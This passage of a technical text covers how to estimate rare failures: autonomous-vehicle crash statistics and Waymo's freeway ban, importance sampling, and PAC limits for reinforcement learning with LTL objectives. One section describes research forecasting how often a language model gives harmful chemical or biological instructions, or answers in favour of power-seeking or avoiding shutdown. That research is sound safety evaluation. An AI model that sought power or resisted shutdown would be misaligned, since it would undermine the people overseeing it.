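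Estimating the death rate itself takes much longer. An estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, requires a record of about (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. If the cars are as safe as human drivers, that means about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer cars would need even more time because deaths would be rarer.

Injuries are easier to study because they are much more common. US drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show a rate no higher than that. This is a minimum, because it assumes the cars injure no one. Estimating an injury rate of that size to within 20% would take about 125 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety for deaths or injuries.

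### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

A large commercial fleet can drive far more miles than the test fleets of 2016 did. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities, had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 183 crashes, compared with the 1,024 expected of human drivers over the same distance, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, based on about three crashes compared with an expected 58.

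The comparison involves some judgement. Police records miss many minor crashes by human drivers, so Waymo raised the human injury figure to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. In an independent review, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles.

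Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it does not establish the same thing, because the calculation assumes that no one dies and that every mile tests the same system. Waymo's published rates combine deaths with serious injuries, and its miles come from many versions of the software.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and that the company then paused its driverless freeway rides in every other market. Waymo said the incidents caused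 no injuries or collisions.

The 82% reduction is evidence that, on average over the streets and software versions so far, Waymo's cars have been involved in fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven cars. The incidents are evidence against the claim that the cars always stay out of closed roads. As a specification, that claim is □(the car is not in a closed area), and one run that violates it refutes it. Both findings can be true because a car that enters a closure without hitting anything adds no injury crash to the total, and the human rates in Waymo's comparison exclude freeways.

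It is less clear how many failures the incidents represent. Three cars with similar software met the same closure, so treating them as three independent trials would probably overstate the evidence about how often the cars fail. But similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, and Waymo began bringing back freeway rides in late July. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite those measures. The new incidents showed that the corrections had not solved the problem, and miles driven before the corrections, however many, could not have shown whether they would.

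Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven in the past. Waymo decides whether each software release is safe enough through a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, and then uses the crash record to check that process.

### Making rare moves common

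In an ordinary test, the door stays open on almost every crossing. In a simulator, the engineer can make the door shut more often and correct for this in the calculation, a method called importance sampling.

Let P(x) be the probability of a run x in normal use and Q(x) its probability under the simulator's altered settings. The engineer draws N runs x₁, …, x_N from the simulator and estimates the failure rate as

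q̂ = (1/N) × the sum of F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The ratio P/Q is the weight of the run. If the altered settings make a failure 5,000 times as common, each occurrence counts 1/5,000 as much. The estimate is then correct on average, provided that the simulator can produce every failure that can occur in normal use.

Estimating q = 0.0001 with a typical error of 10% takes about a million ordinary trips. The number of failures varies by about the square root of its average, so the engineer needs about 100 failures, which vary by about 10. If the simulator shuts the door half the time, 100 trips are enough. The door shuts on about 50 of them, give or take 5, and each of those trips has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. With exactly 50 failures, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001.

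To do this, the engineer must know that the door can shut and how often it normally does. In this simple game, those facts already give the failure rate, so the simulation adds nothing. The method becomes useful when the result also depends on what the robot does next. Suppose the robot can force the door open again in 80% of cases, but the engineer doesn't know this. The true failure rate is then 0.00002. Estimating it to within 10% would take about 5 million ordinary trials, but only about 900 in a simulator that shuts the door half the time.

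An error in the assumed normal probability also makes the estimate wrong. If the real door shuts on one crossing in 1,000 and the engineer has assumed one in 10,000, the estimate will be ten times too low. Simulating more trips will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

### Failures the sampler leaves out

Suppose the corridor also has a weak floor panel that gives way on one crossing in 1,000. The true failure rate is now about 0.0011, and the panel causes most of the failures. The engineer does not know about the panel, but the simulator includes it at its normal rate and still shuts the door half the time.

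In about 95% of tests with 100 trips, the panel never gives way while the door is open. The engineer then sees only failures with the door shut, gets an estimate near 0.0001 and calculates an error of about 10%. The estimate is actually eleven times too low, but the engineer can't tell this from the data. In most of the remaining tests, the panel gives way once with the door open. That trip has a weight of about 2, so it raises the estimate to about 0.02, which is far too high. The estimates average out to the right value over many tests, but the engineer normally runs only one and will probably get an estimate that looks precise and is far too low.

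If the simulator leaves the panel out entirely, even the average is wrong, and further runs will never correct it.

Running ordinary trials as well is a useful safeguard. If the simulator contains the panel, or the trials take place in the real corridor, 2,995 trips without a failure would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that failures of all kinds, known and unknown, occur on at most one trip in 1,000. With the panel present, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of these trips would fail. This check requires many more trips than the 100 altered ones, but it does not depend on the engineer's list of what can go wrong.

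Splitting is another way to reach rare failures when they develop in stages. For a car, the stages might be that another vehicle comes within 20 metres, then within 5 metres, and then hits it. The simulator saves the state of every run that reaches a stage and starts several new runs from there. The engineer estimates the probability of getting from each stage to the next and multiplies the results.

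If a failure with probability 0.0001 consists of four stages that each have probability 0.1, splitting can estimate its probability with an error of about 10% using about 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in all. Ordinary trials would need a million. The engineer does not need to know the normal probabilities, because the simulator still draws every move from its usual distribution. However, the simulator must be able to restart from any saved state, and splitting helps only if the stages lead towards the failure. It does not help with a door that shuts without warning, because there is no intermediate stage. Likewise, runs that a tester selects because another car is close would rarely reveal a camera that fails on an empty road.

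### Learning which situations are dangerous

To use importance sampling, someone has to decide which moves to make more common. This is easy in a game with one door, but a driving simulator has an enormous number of possible situations. The natural approach is to learn from past failures, but a good controller rarely fails, so there are few failures to learn from.

Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used data from weaker controllers to find rare failures in a simulated walking humanoid and in simulated driving. Weaker but related policies fail much more often, and their runs have already been recorded during training. The method uses these records to predict which situations are dangerous, tests the final policy mostly in those situations, and reweights the results so that the estimated failure rate stays unbiased. In both settings, it found failures and estimated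 their rates several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary trials, in minutes to hours instead of days.

The speed depends on the final policy failing in situations similar to those where the weaker ones failed. This assumption is reasonable if training steadily makes the same failures rarer, but less reliable if late training introduces a new kind of failure, comparable to the floor panel.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated cars to create dangerous situations around an automated vehicle. Most moments of ordinary driving contain no danger, so learning from all of them is slow. The researchers removed the safe moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The simulated cars learned when to make a hazardous manoeuvre and which one, and the researchers reweighted the test results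 to correct for the extra danger. In tests of a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks, with simulated traffic around it, the method sped up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

The normal behavior of the traffic came from recordings of human driving. The probabilities used in the weights must also come from these recordings, even for rare moves that appear in them only a few times or not at all. Needing far fewer test runs therefore does not solve the problem of measuring how often rare moves occur.

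### Forecasting rare language-model behavior

For a language model that answers the public, the environment moves are the users' queries. Developers may test it on a few thousand queries before release, but widely used models receive billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict from a small, clean test how a model will behave on many more queries.

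The method relies on the fact that a language model chooses its answers partly at random. A model that refuses a dangerous request on one attempt may still comply on one attempt in 10,000. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Estimating it makes a test with no failures more informative, because the model may have been much more likely to comply with one refused query than with another.

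The forecast then works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through these points and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

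Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, predicts that for a broad class of distributions, −log p shrinks by a nearly constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, where p is the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query. As an invented example, suppose p is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000.

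Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model generated 100,000 queries for each. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

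The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. On average they were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores.

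In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to each of 10,000 queries and checked the answers for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted when the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

They also studied unwanted actions that a model takes without a malicious user. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no prompt in the test had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the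 advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what a model does in longer tasks.

The total risk can also be high when no single query is dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.00003, the probability that at least one answer shows the behavior is about 95%, by the same calculation as for the fleet of robots and the door. The method's forecasts of this total risk, made from 1,000 queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

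A forecast of this kind replaces many trials with an assumption about the shape of the tail. The assumption can fail if a separate group of queries behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses an obscure trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and the fitted line describes only those. In the door game, 1,000 crossings with an open door all look alike, so a forecast would need some measure of near misses, such as how far the door swung on each crossing.

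Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Their experiments do not cover new kinds of use or attackers who adapt their queries to the model's answers. They tested extrapolation by a factor of at most 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion means a factor of a million. They also considered searching directly for a query that causes a failure, but such a search may find one too rare to matter in use, or miss others that do matter. They suggest repeating the forecast after release with users' actual queries. This would reduce the effect of a changing distribution and give a developer some warning as the highest elicitation probabilities rise.

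## Why requirements without a time limit defeat finite sampling

In the calculations so far, a rare event mattered in proportion to how often it happened. A door that shuts on one crossing in a million traps one robot in a million, so an engineer who never sees it shut makes only a small error by ignoring it. A rare event can matter much more when a requirement has no deadline. A robot that must eventually reach its goal, or must never fall down a shaft, may run for so long that an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step will almost certainly happen. That event can decide whether the policy succeeds, and no fixed number of samples is enough to reveal it in every environment.

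### Two buildings that look alike

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and observing the results. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that reinforcement learning algorithms cannot give PAC guarantees for requirements without a time limit. Their central example works like a variant of the door game.

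A robot stands in a hall with two jammed doors. At each step it pushes one of them, and that door opens with probability p. In building A, the left door leads to the goal and the right door to the trap. In building B, the doors are swapped. The specification, ◇goal, sets no limit on the number of pushes, so a robot that always pushes the correct door reaches the goal with probability 1.

A learning method may try N pushes and must then return a policy. Until a door opens, the two buildings produce identical samples. The argument then runs as follows:

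1. Whatever policy the robot follows, a door opens sooner or later. If the robot is pushing the left door at that moment, it succeeds in building A and would have failed in building B. If it is pushing the right door, the reverse is true. The policy's success probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1.
2. The best possible success probability is 1 in both buildings. For any ε below ½, no policy can be within ε of the best in both, because its two success probabilities would then add up to more than 1.
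3. If no door has opened during sampling, the method cannot tell the buildings apart. In at least one of them, it returns a good policy with probability at most ½.
4. The probability that no door opens in N pushes is (1 − p)ᴺ, so in one of the buildings the method fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

A PAC guarantee allows a failure probability of at most δ. The method therefore needs ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, which gives

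N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is about 2,300 samples at p = 0.001 and 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. It holds even if the method can sample from any state.

The formula looks much like the one for clean trials, but with clean trials the engineer could choose the highest acceptable failure rate and calculate how many trials to run. Here no value of p is small enough to ignore, because a robot that keeps pushing the wrong door ends up in the trap with probability 1 for every p above zero. If the method uses a million samples and p is one in 100 million, there is a 99% chance that no sample will show a door opening, in which case the method's choice of door is no better than a coin toss.

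### Which requirements a method can learn

Yang and colleagues call a formula PAC-learnable if a single method works for it in every MDP, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it has a fixed horizon, meaning a number of steps H after which the verdict on every run is final. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" has such a horizon, but "eventually reach the goal", "always stay upright" and "visit every room again and again" do not.

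Yang and colleagues extend the two-door example to every formula without a horizon. They show that each such formula has an infinite run whose verdict could still change at any time. A pole that stays upright forever satisfies "always upright", but a fall at any point would reverse the verdict. A robot that waits forever violates "eventually reach the goal", but it could still arrive at any point. They then build an environment in which the run repeats its undecided part while the doors stay jammed. One door leads to an ending that satisfies the formula and the other to an ending that violates it, so choosing between the endings is the same problem as choosing between the doors.

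Conversely, if the first H steps always determine whether the formula is satisfied, a method can treat satisfying it as a reward received by step H. Methods with proven sample bounds already existed for collecting rewards over a fixed number of steps.

In the original door game, every run ends in the goal or the trap within three steps, so ◇goal is equivalent to "reach the goal within three steps". A designer who knows this can add the deadline and get a PAC guarantee, but samples alone don't establish that no run can last longer.

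Yang and colleagues also tested several published learning methods. In the environment with two doors, they ran each method with up to 100,000 samples for five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and measured how often it returned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For each p, the success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but smaller values of p needed more samples. A second environment, adapted from an earlier case study, led to the same conclusion.

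Their lower bound on the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. For a 90% success rate, it rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001. They describe this growth as exponential, which fits the spacing of the test values, each about a third of the one before, but the growth is not exponential in 1/p. Learning can therefore be quick when p is large, but the designer does not know p and so cannot tell when the method has taken enough samples.

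### Small errors and safety requirements

Alur, Bansal and colleagues independently proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC method exists for safety requirements. They also gave an example in which a tiny change in the probabilities reverses the best policy.

The example can be pictured as a robot that must never fall down a shaft and can either stay on a platform or jump to a ledge. At first the platform is stable and the ledge always collapses, so staying succeeds with probability 1 and jumping with probability 0. If each probability changes by δ, the platform tips over with probability δ at every step, and the ledge holds permanently with probability δ. A robot that stays forever is then certain to fall eventually, so the best policy is to jump at once, which succeeds only with probability δ.

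If δ is one in a million, no realistic number of samples will reliably distinguish the two versions. A method can estimate every probability to within one part in a million and still return a policy that always fails. A deadline removes the problem. If the robot only has to survive 1,000 steps, staying on the platform succeeds with probability 1 in the first version and 0.999 in the second, so it is a good policy in both.

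Alur and colleagues rule out PAC methods altogether with the example of a robot that starts on one platform and can move permanently to another. In building A, the first platform is solid and the second tips with probability δ at each step. In building B, the platforms are reversed. Each building has a perfectly safe policy, but for any ε below ½, no single policy is within ε of the best in both.

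Suppose a method outputs its current policy after every sample and guarantees, with probability 0.9, that no more than 1,000 of its outputs will ever be bad. Consider its first 2,001 outputs when δ is 0.00005. In either building, there is about a 90% chance that no platform tips during this time. So in each building, the probability that no platform tips and the guarantee holds must be at least 0.8. But when no platform tips, the method behaves the same way in both buildings, and each of its 2,001 outputs is bad in at least one of them. At least 1,001 outputs are therefore bad in one of the buildings, so the same outputs cannot meet the guarantee in both. Meeting it in one building rules out meeting it in the other, so the two probabilities cannot both be at least 0.8. A guarantee that allowed more bad outputs would fail in the same way for a smaller δ.

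### Discounted rewards

Most reinforcement learning methods maximize a discounted reward. They multiply the reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, once for every step the robot takes to earn it. PAC methods exist for discounted rewards because events in the distant future hardly affect the total. Designers therefore often translate "eventually reach the goal" into a reward of 1 at the goal.

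In the door game, this translation can select the wrong route. Suppose the door shuts on one crossing in 200 and γ is 0.99. The corridor takes two steps and succeeds with probability 0.995, so its average reward is 0.995 × 0.99² ≈ 0.975. The loop takes three steps and always succeeds, but its reward is only 0.99³ ≈ 0.970. The method therefore selects the corridor, even though the loop is more likely to reach the goal.

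The loop yields more only if γ is greater than the probability that the door stays open. If the door shuts once in a million crossings, γ would have to exceed 0.999999. To choose γ correctly, the designer would have to know how rare the failure is, which the samples may not show.

Alur and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For reachability, no discounted reward scheme fixed in advance selects an optimal policy under all transition probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the whole history of the run. Several published translations are correct when their parameters are close enough to a limit, but how close they must be depends on the unknown probabilities.

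### Proving that a given policy will arrive

A designer may already have a policy and only want to prove that it works. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) studied whether samples are enough for this seemingly easier task when the requirement is almost-sure reachability, which means that the policy reaches its target with probability 1.

The proof takes the form of a certificate called a ranking supermartingale. It gives each state s a rank V(s), which is never negative. At every state outside the target, the rank must fall on average by at least some fixed amount c > 0:

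V(s) ≥ E[V(next state)] + c.

E stands for the average over the possible next states. The rank may rise on individual steps, as long as it falls on average. Because it falls by at least c per step on average and cannot go below zero, the average time to reach the target is at most V(s)/c steps, so the probability of never arriving is zero.

Suppose a robot keeps pushing a jammed door, and each push has probability 0.01 of getting the robot through to the goal. Give the state in front of the door rank 100 and the goal rank 0. After one push, the average rank is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99, a drop of 1. The rank of 100 is also the average number of pushes needed. In any finite MDP where the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state, the average number of steps remaining is a valid rank, with c = 1.

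The round numbers from solving the door game are a special case. Along the loop they fall from 3 to 0, by exactly 1 at every step. However, Akshay and colleagues require a certificate to cover all states in the model, including those the policy never visits. The trap never leads to the goal, so no certificate exists for the full door game, even if the robot always takes the loop. The designer has to remove the corridor and the trap from the model before a certificate can exist.

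### Why samples cannot replace the proof

If the designer knows all the probabilities, checking a certificate is simple arithmetic. Akshay and colleagues show that a designer who has only samples cannot guarantee a correct answer within a number of samples that depends only on δ and the size of the MDP.

Their example has three states. In a simplified version, the robot walks from the first state to the second, where it pushes a jammed door. Each push opens the door to the goal with probability r. The ranks 2, 1 and 0 form a valid certificate for every r above zero, because each push lowers the rank by r on average. If r is zero, the door never opens and the certificate is invalid.

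A checking program that has only seen the door stay shut cannot tell whether r is zero or just very small. To reliably reject the certificate when r is zero, it must usually reject after N failed pushes. But then it will also usually reject a valid certificate when r is positive but very small. As in the calculation for clean trials, the number of pushes needed to see the door open grows as r shrinks, so no fixed number is enough for every positive r.

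Akshay and colleagues use the same example to argue that no method can produce a certificate from samples. This part of the proof has a gap, because a method that always returned the ranks 2, 1 and 0 would be right for every r above zero without taking any samples.

Suppose rooms X and Y each have one jammed exit, and there are two possible environments. In the first, X leads to Y and Y leads to the goal, so X must have the higher rank. In the second, Y leads to X and X leads to the goal, so Y must have the higher rank. No set of ranks is valid for both, and the samples are identical until a jammed exit opens. The earlier calculation for the two buildings therefore applies here too.

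### Knowing the graph or the smallest probability

All these proofs rely on transitions whose probability can be arbitrarily small. A guarantee becomes possible when the designer knows a lower bound on the probability of important transitions, or an upper bound on how long a run can take to settle.

One option is a known lower limit on every transition probability that is not zero, written p_min. The formula for clean trials then gives the number of visits n to a state and action that keeps the probability of missing an existing transition to at most δ:

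n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

If every possible transition has probability at least p_min = 0.01, the chance of missing a given successor after 688 visits is less than 0.1%. A transition's absence from the samples is then evidence that it does not exist.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) builds a practical method on this assumption. The method divides the permitted error among all the transitions it may have to estimate. For 100 states with two actions each, p_min = 0.01 and a total error of 5%, the required number of visits to each state-action pair rises from 688 to 1,284. The increase is small because the number of visits grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks.

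The method keeps a lower and an upper bound on the probability of success. It calculates a cautious lower estimate of each transition probability from the observed frequencies. These estimates add up to less than 1, and the method counts the remainder as certain failure for the lower bound and certain success for the upper bound.

In one example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. Five samples reach the target once and the dead end four times. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the method gives the dead end a probability of at least 0.32, so the chance of success is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, it can narrow the range for the chance of success to roughly 0.45 to 0.55. According to Ashok and colleagues, an earlier method would have needed more than a billion steps before it could first update its bounds.

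The assumption about p_min matters most when a run appears to be looping. The method can lower the upper bound to zero only if the run cannot leave the loop, and it treats the loop as inescapable after enough visits without an observed exit.

Ashok and colleagues compared this with a setting in which the method also knows how many successors each action has. It can then continue until it has seen them all, which reveals the graph of possible transitions. They ran both versions on 16 benchmarks for 30 minutes each:

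- With p_min alone, the final range was narrower than 0.1 on six benchmarks. On five it was still the whole interval from 0 to 1, which says nothing about the policy.
- With the number of successors as well, the range was narrower than 0.1 on all 16.

This is a large gain from information that includes no probabilities. In one benchmark, a wireless network model, the range shrank from 0.87 to practically zero.

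Samples cannot supply p_min, because a rarer transition may always remain unseen. Ashok and colleagues point out that chemists often know limits on reaction rates, and that a tool can read p_min from a model written as a program. For a real door, the designer would have to justify p_min another way. If the designer assumes 0.01 but the door shuts on one crossing in 10,000, there is about a 93% chance that it will stay open for all 688 crossings. The method will then wrongly rule out the door shutting.

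### Knowing how long runs take

Another approach is to assume a limit on the time a system needs to show its long-run behavior. Researchers have used the mixing time, which measures how quickly a system settles down. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, introduced a related measure, the ε-recurrence time T. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps enters a set of states that it will never leave and visits every state in that set at least twice, so the first T steps are a good guide to how the run behaves forever after.

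If the designer knows T, the required number of samples grows only polynomially with T, 1/ε and the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee covers all LTL requirements and does not need the transition graph. The number of samples can still be large. Perez and colleagues tested their method in a small grid with 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19 steps, where a robot had to visit two cells again and again. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula gives about 71 million observations of each state and action, and this guarantees only a policy within 0.3 of the best.

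The method took about 40 minutes, and every observed policy was optimal. In a second example, far fewer observations were usually enough. The theoretical numbers therefore seem very cautious, but a designer who stops earlier loses the guarantee.

A designer who knows only p_min can calculate an upper limit on T, but it may be too large to be useful. For 10 states, p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the formula in Perez and colleagues gives about 7 × 10²¹ steps. The limit allows for an environment in which the robot must make many unlikely moves in a row.

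For reachability, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, used the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps a run takes to reach the target, counting only the runs that do reach it. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) extends this approach to games and shows how the distance yields a deadline. If the distance is at most L, a deadline of

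H = 2(L + 1)/ε

changes the success probability by at most ε/2. The reason is that if successful runs take L steps on average, no more than a fraction L/H of them can take longer than H steps. For L = 100 and ε = 0.05, the deadline is 4,040 steps. The method can then solve the problem with this deadline and use the other half of ε for sampling error.

In the hall with two jammed doors, L is 1/p, so giving the method an upper bound of 100 on L also gives it a lower bound of 0.01 on p.

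### The price of a certificate

With a known p_min, a method can also learn certificates. Akshay and colleagues first estimate the transition probabilities from samples, then use the average time to reach the target in the estimated model as the rank. In that model, the rank falls by exactly 1 per step.

The average rank may fall by less in the real environment. Let η be the total error in the estimated probabilities and B the highest rank of any state. The error can raise the average next rank by at most Bη, so the rank still falls by at least 1 − Bη on average. The certificate is therefore valid there if η is less than 1/B.

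B can be enormous. Let D be the greatest shortest-path distance, in steps, from any state to the target. In the worst case, the robot must take D unlikely steps in a row. If three jammed doors each open with probability 0.01, and every failed push sends the robot back to the start, it needs about a million steps on average, compared with 300 if a failed push leaves it where it is.

A designer who doesn't know which case applies must plan for the worse one. Akshay and colleagues prove that the required number of samples is polynomial in 2D(2/p_min)ᴰ, which grows exponentially with the distance D. At p_min = 0.01, this expression equals 48 million for a distance of three steps and about 2 × 10²⁴ for ten. The designer usually doesn't know D either, and may have to assume it is as large as the number of states minus one.

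Akshay and colleagues leave open whether this exponential growth is necessary. A different certificate avoids it if the designer can sample from any chosen state. Whether a policy reaches its target with probability 1 from every state depends only on the graph, so the ranks do not have to reflect the exact probabilities. With p_min = 0.01, states at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 can have the ranks 0, 1, 1.005 and 1.005025. From distance 1, the rank falls by 1 with probability at least 0.01 and otherwise rises by at most 0.005025, so it falls on average. It also falls on average from distances 2 and 3.

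These ranks work for all probabilities of at least 0.01, and the designer needs to observe only one step towards the target from each state. For three states outside the target and a total error of 5%, 408 samples from each state are enough. The ranks prove that the robot will arrive but give a very poor estimate of when. If the designer can only start runs from the beginning, reaching the distant states may take a very long time.

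Akshay and colleagues tested how well their own certificates carry over from one model to another. For seven MDPs, they calculated the certificate in one version, changed the probabilities slightly, and checked the certificate in the changed version:

| Benchmark | Total error η | Highest rank B | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle, all forward steps 0.01 | 0.0167 | 200 | −2.333 | 0.500 |
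| Cycle, one forward step 0.01 | 0.020 | 82.5 | −0.650 | 0.783 |
| Cycle, all forward steps 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
| Graph without cycles | 0.010 | 3.132 | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Grid | 0.010 | 5.001 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| Chain | 0.010 | 15.695 | 0.843 | 0.997 |
| 100 states | 0.010 | 10,666.7 | −105.667 | 0.958 |

A positive number in the last column means that the certificate is valid in the changed version. The number was positive in all seven cases, including the three where the theory gives no guarantee. Akshay and colleagues conclude that their condition is conservative, because one state with a very high rank can violate it without endangering the certificate elsewhere.

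The results also depend on where the errors are. In the first benchmark, one state has rank 150 and leads directly to the target with probability 0.01. Suppose the changed version lowered this probability to 0.003 and made the robot stay put more often. The total error would be 0.014, less than in the actual test, but the average rank would rise slightly at that state and the certificate would fail. All these values also come from exact calculations on known models. The table therefore shows that the certificates tolerated seven particular changes, but it does not measure how often certificates learned from samples would be valid.

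### Reaching the best policy without knowing when

A method can also drop the limit on the number of samples and guarantee only that it will eventually find the best policy. Alur and colleagues asked whether this is possible for LTL. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) credits Le and colleagues with the first positive answer, a 2024 method whose policies get ever closer to the best. The paper's own method for reachability gives the stronger guarantee that, with probability 1, it returns only optimal policies after some finite stage.

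The method guesses p_min and keeps lowering the guess. In stage k, it assumes that p_min is 1/2ᵏ and also sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. It then runs enough simulations for a PAC guarantee under these assumptions and returns a policy. The proof has three parts:

1. The guess eventually falls below the true p_min, however small that is. From then on, the PAC guarantee in each stage is valid.
2. The method considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state, and a finite MDP has finitely many of these. There is therefore a gap between the best success probability and the next best. Once ε is smaller than this gap, any policy within ε of the best must itself be optimal.
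3. The permitted failure probabilities 1/2ᵏ have a finite sum. By a standard result in probability theory, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages then fail.

If the rarest transition has probability one in a million, the guess becomes small enough at stage 20. But the designer doesn't know this probability, so they can't tell at stage 20 that the guarantee has begun to hold. Stopping the method at any particular stage therefore gives no guarantee that the current policy is good, which is why the result is compatible with the impossibility theorems.

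Palasamudram and colleagues tested a modified version on nine benchmarks, with ten trials each. The policies typically reached their final success rate by stage 2, but in one benchmark the lower and upper bounds on the best success probability began to converge only around stage 16. The method had found a good policy long before there was evidence that it was good, and a designer who needs that evidence before using the robot has to go by the later stage.

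### A deadline does not cover the worst case

Replacing "eventually" with "within H steps" makes a PAC guarantee possible because a sufficiently rare transition has little effect on the probability of success within the deadline. If the deadline is 1,000 steps, a fault with a one-in-a-million chance per step occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000. With ε set to 0.01, a method may ignore this fault, just as it may choose the corridor when the door shuts on one crossing in 200.

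Lowering ε reduces the permitted shortfall but never removes it. A designer can get closer to a worst-case guarantee by using p_min and enough samples to learn the graph, then solving the game on that graph. In the door game with p_min = 0.01, if the door can shut, a method that samples the corridor 688 times has less than a 0.1% chance of missing the "shut" move. Once the graph includes this move, the solver chooses the loop.

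This procedure still assumes that the door's behavior during sampling follows fixed probabilities. A person who holds the door open for all 688 crossings and shuts it on the next one violates that assumption, so the method may leave "shut" out of the graph and send the robot into the corridor.

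## When an opponent chooses the environment's moves

A person operating a door may choose each move with the robot in mind. The door may then have no fixed probability of shutting that trials could estimate.

### Average and worst-case success

Let P(σ, τ) be the probability that a controller strategy σ meets its specification when the environment follows the strategy τ. Trials run σ against whatever behavior τ₀ the environment shows at the time, so they estimate the average-case success

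P(σ, τ₀).

The worst-case success of σ is

inf P(σ, τ) over all environment strategies τ,

where inf, the infimum, is the lowest value that P takes or comes arbitrarily close to. Suppose τ₀ is a door that shuts at random on one crossing in 10,000. In the door game, the two quantities are:

| Robot's policy | Average-case success | Worst-case success |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the corridor | 0.9999 | 0 |
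| Toss a coin between corridor and loop | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| Always take the loop | 1 | 1 |

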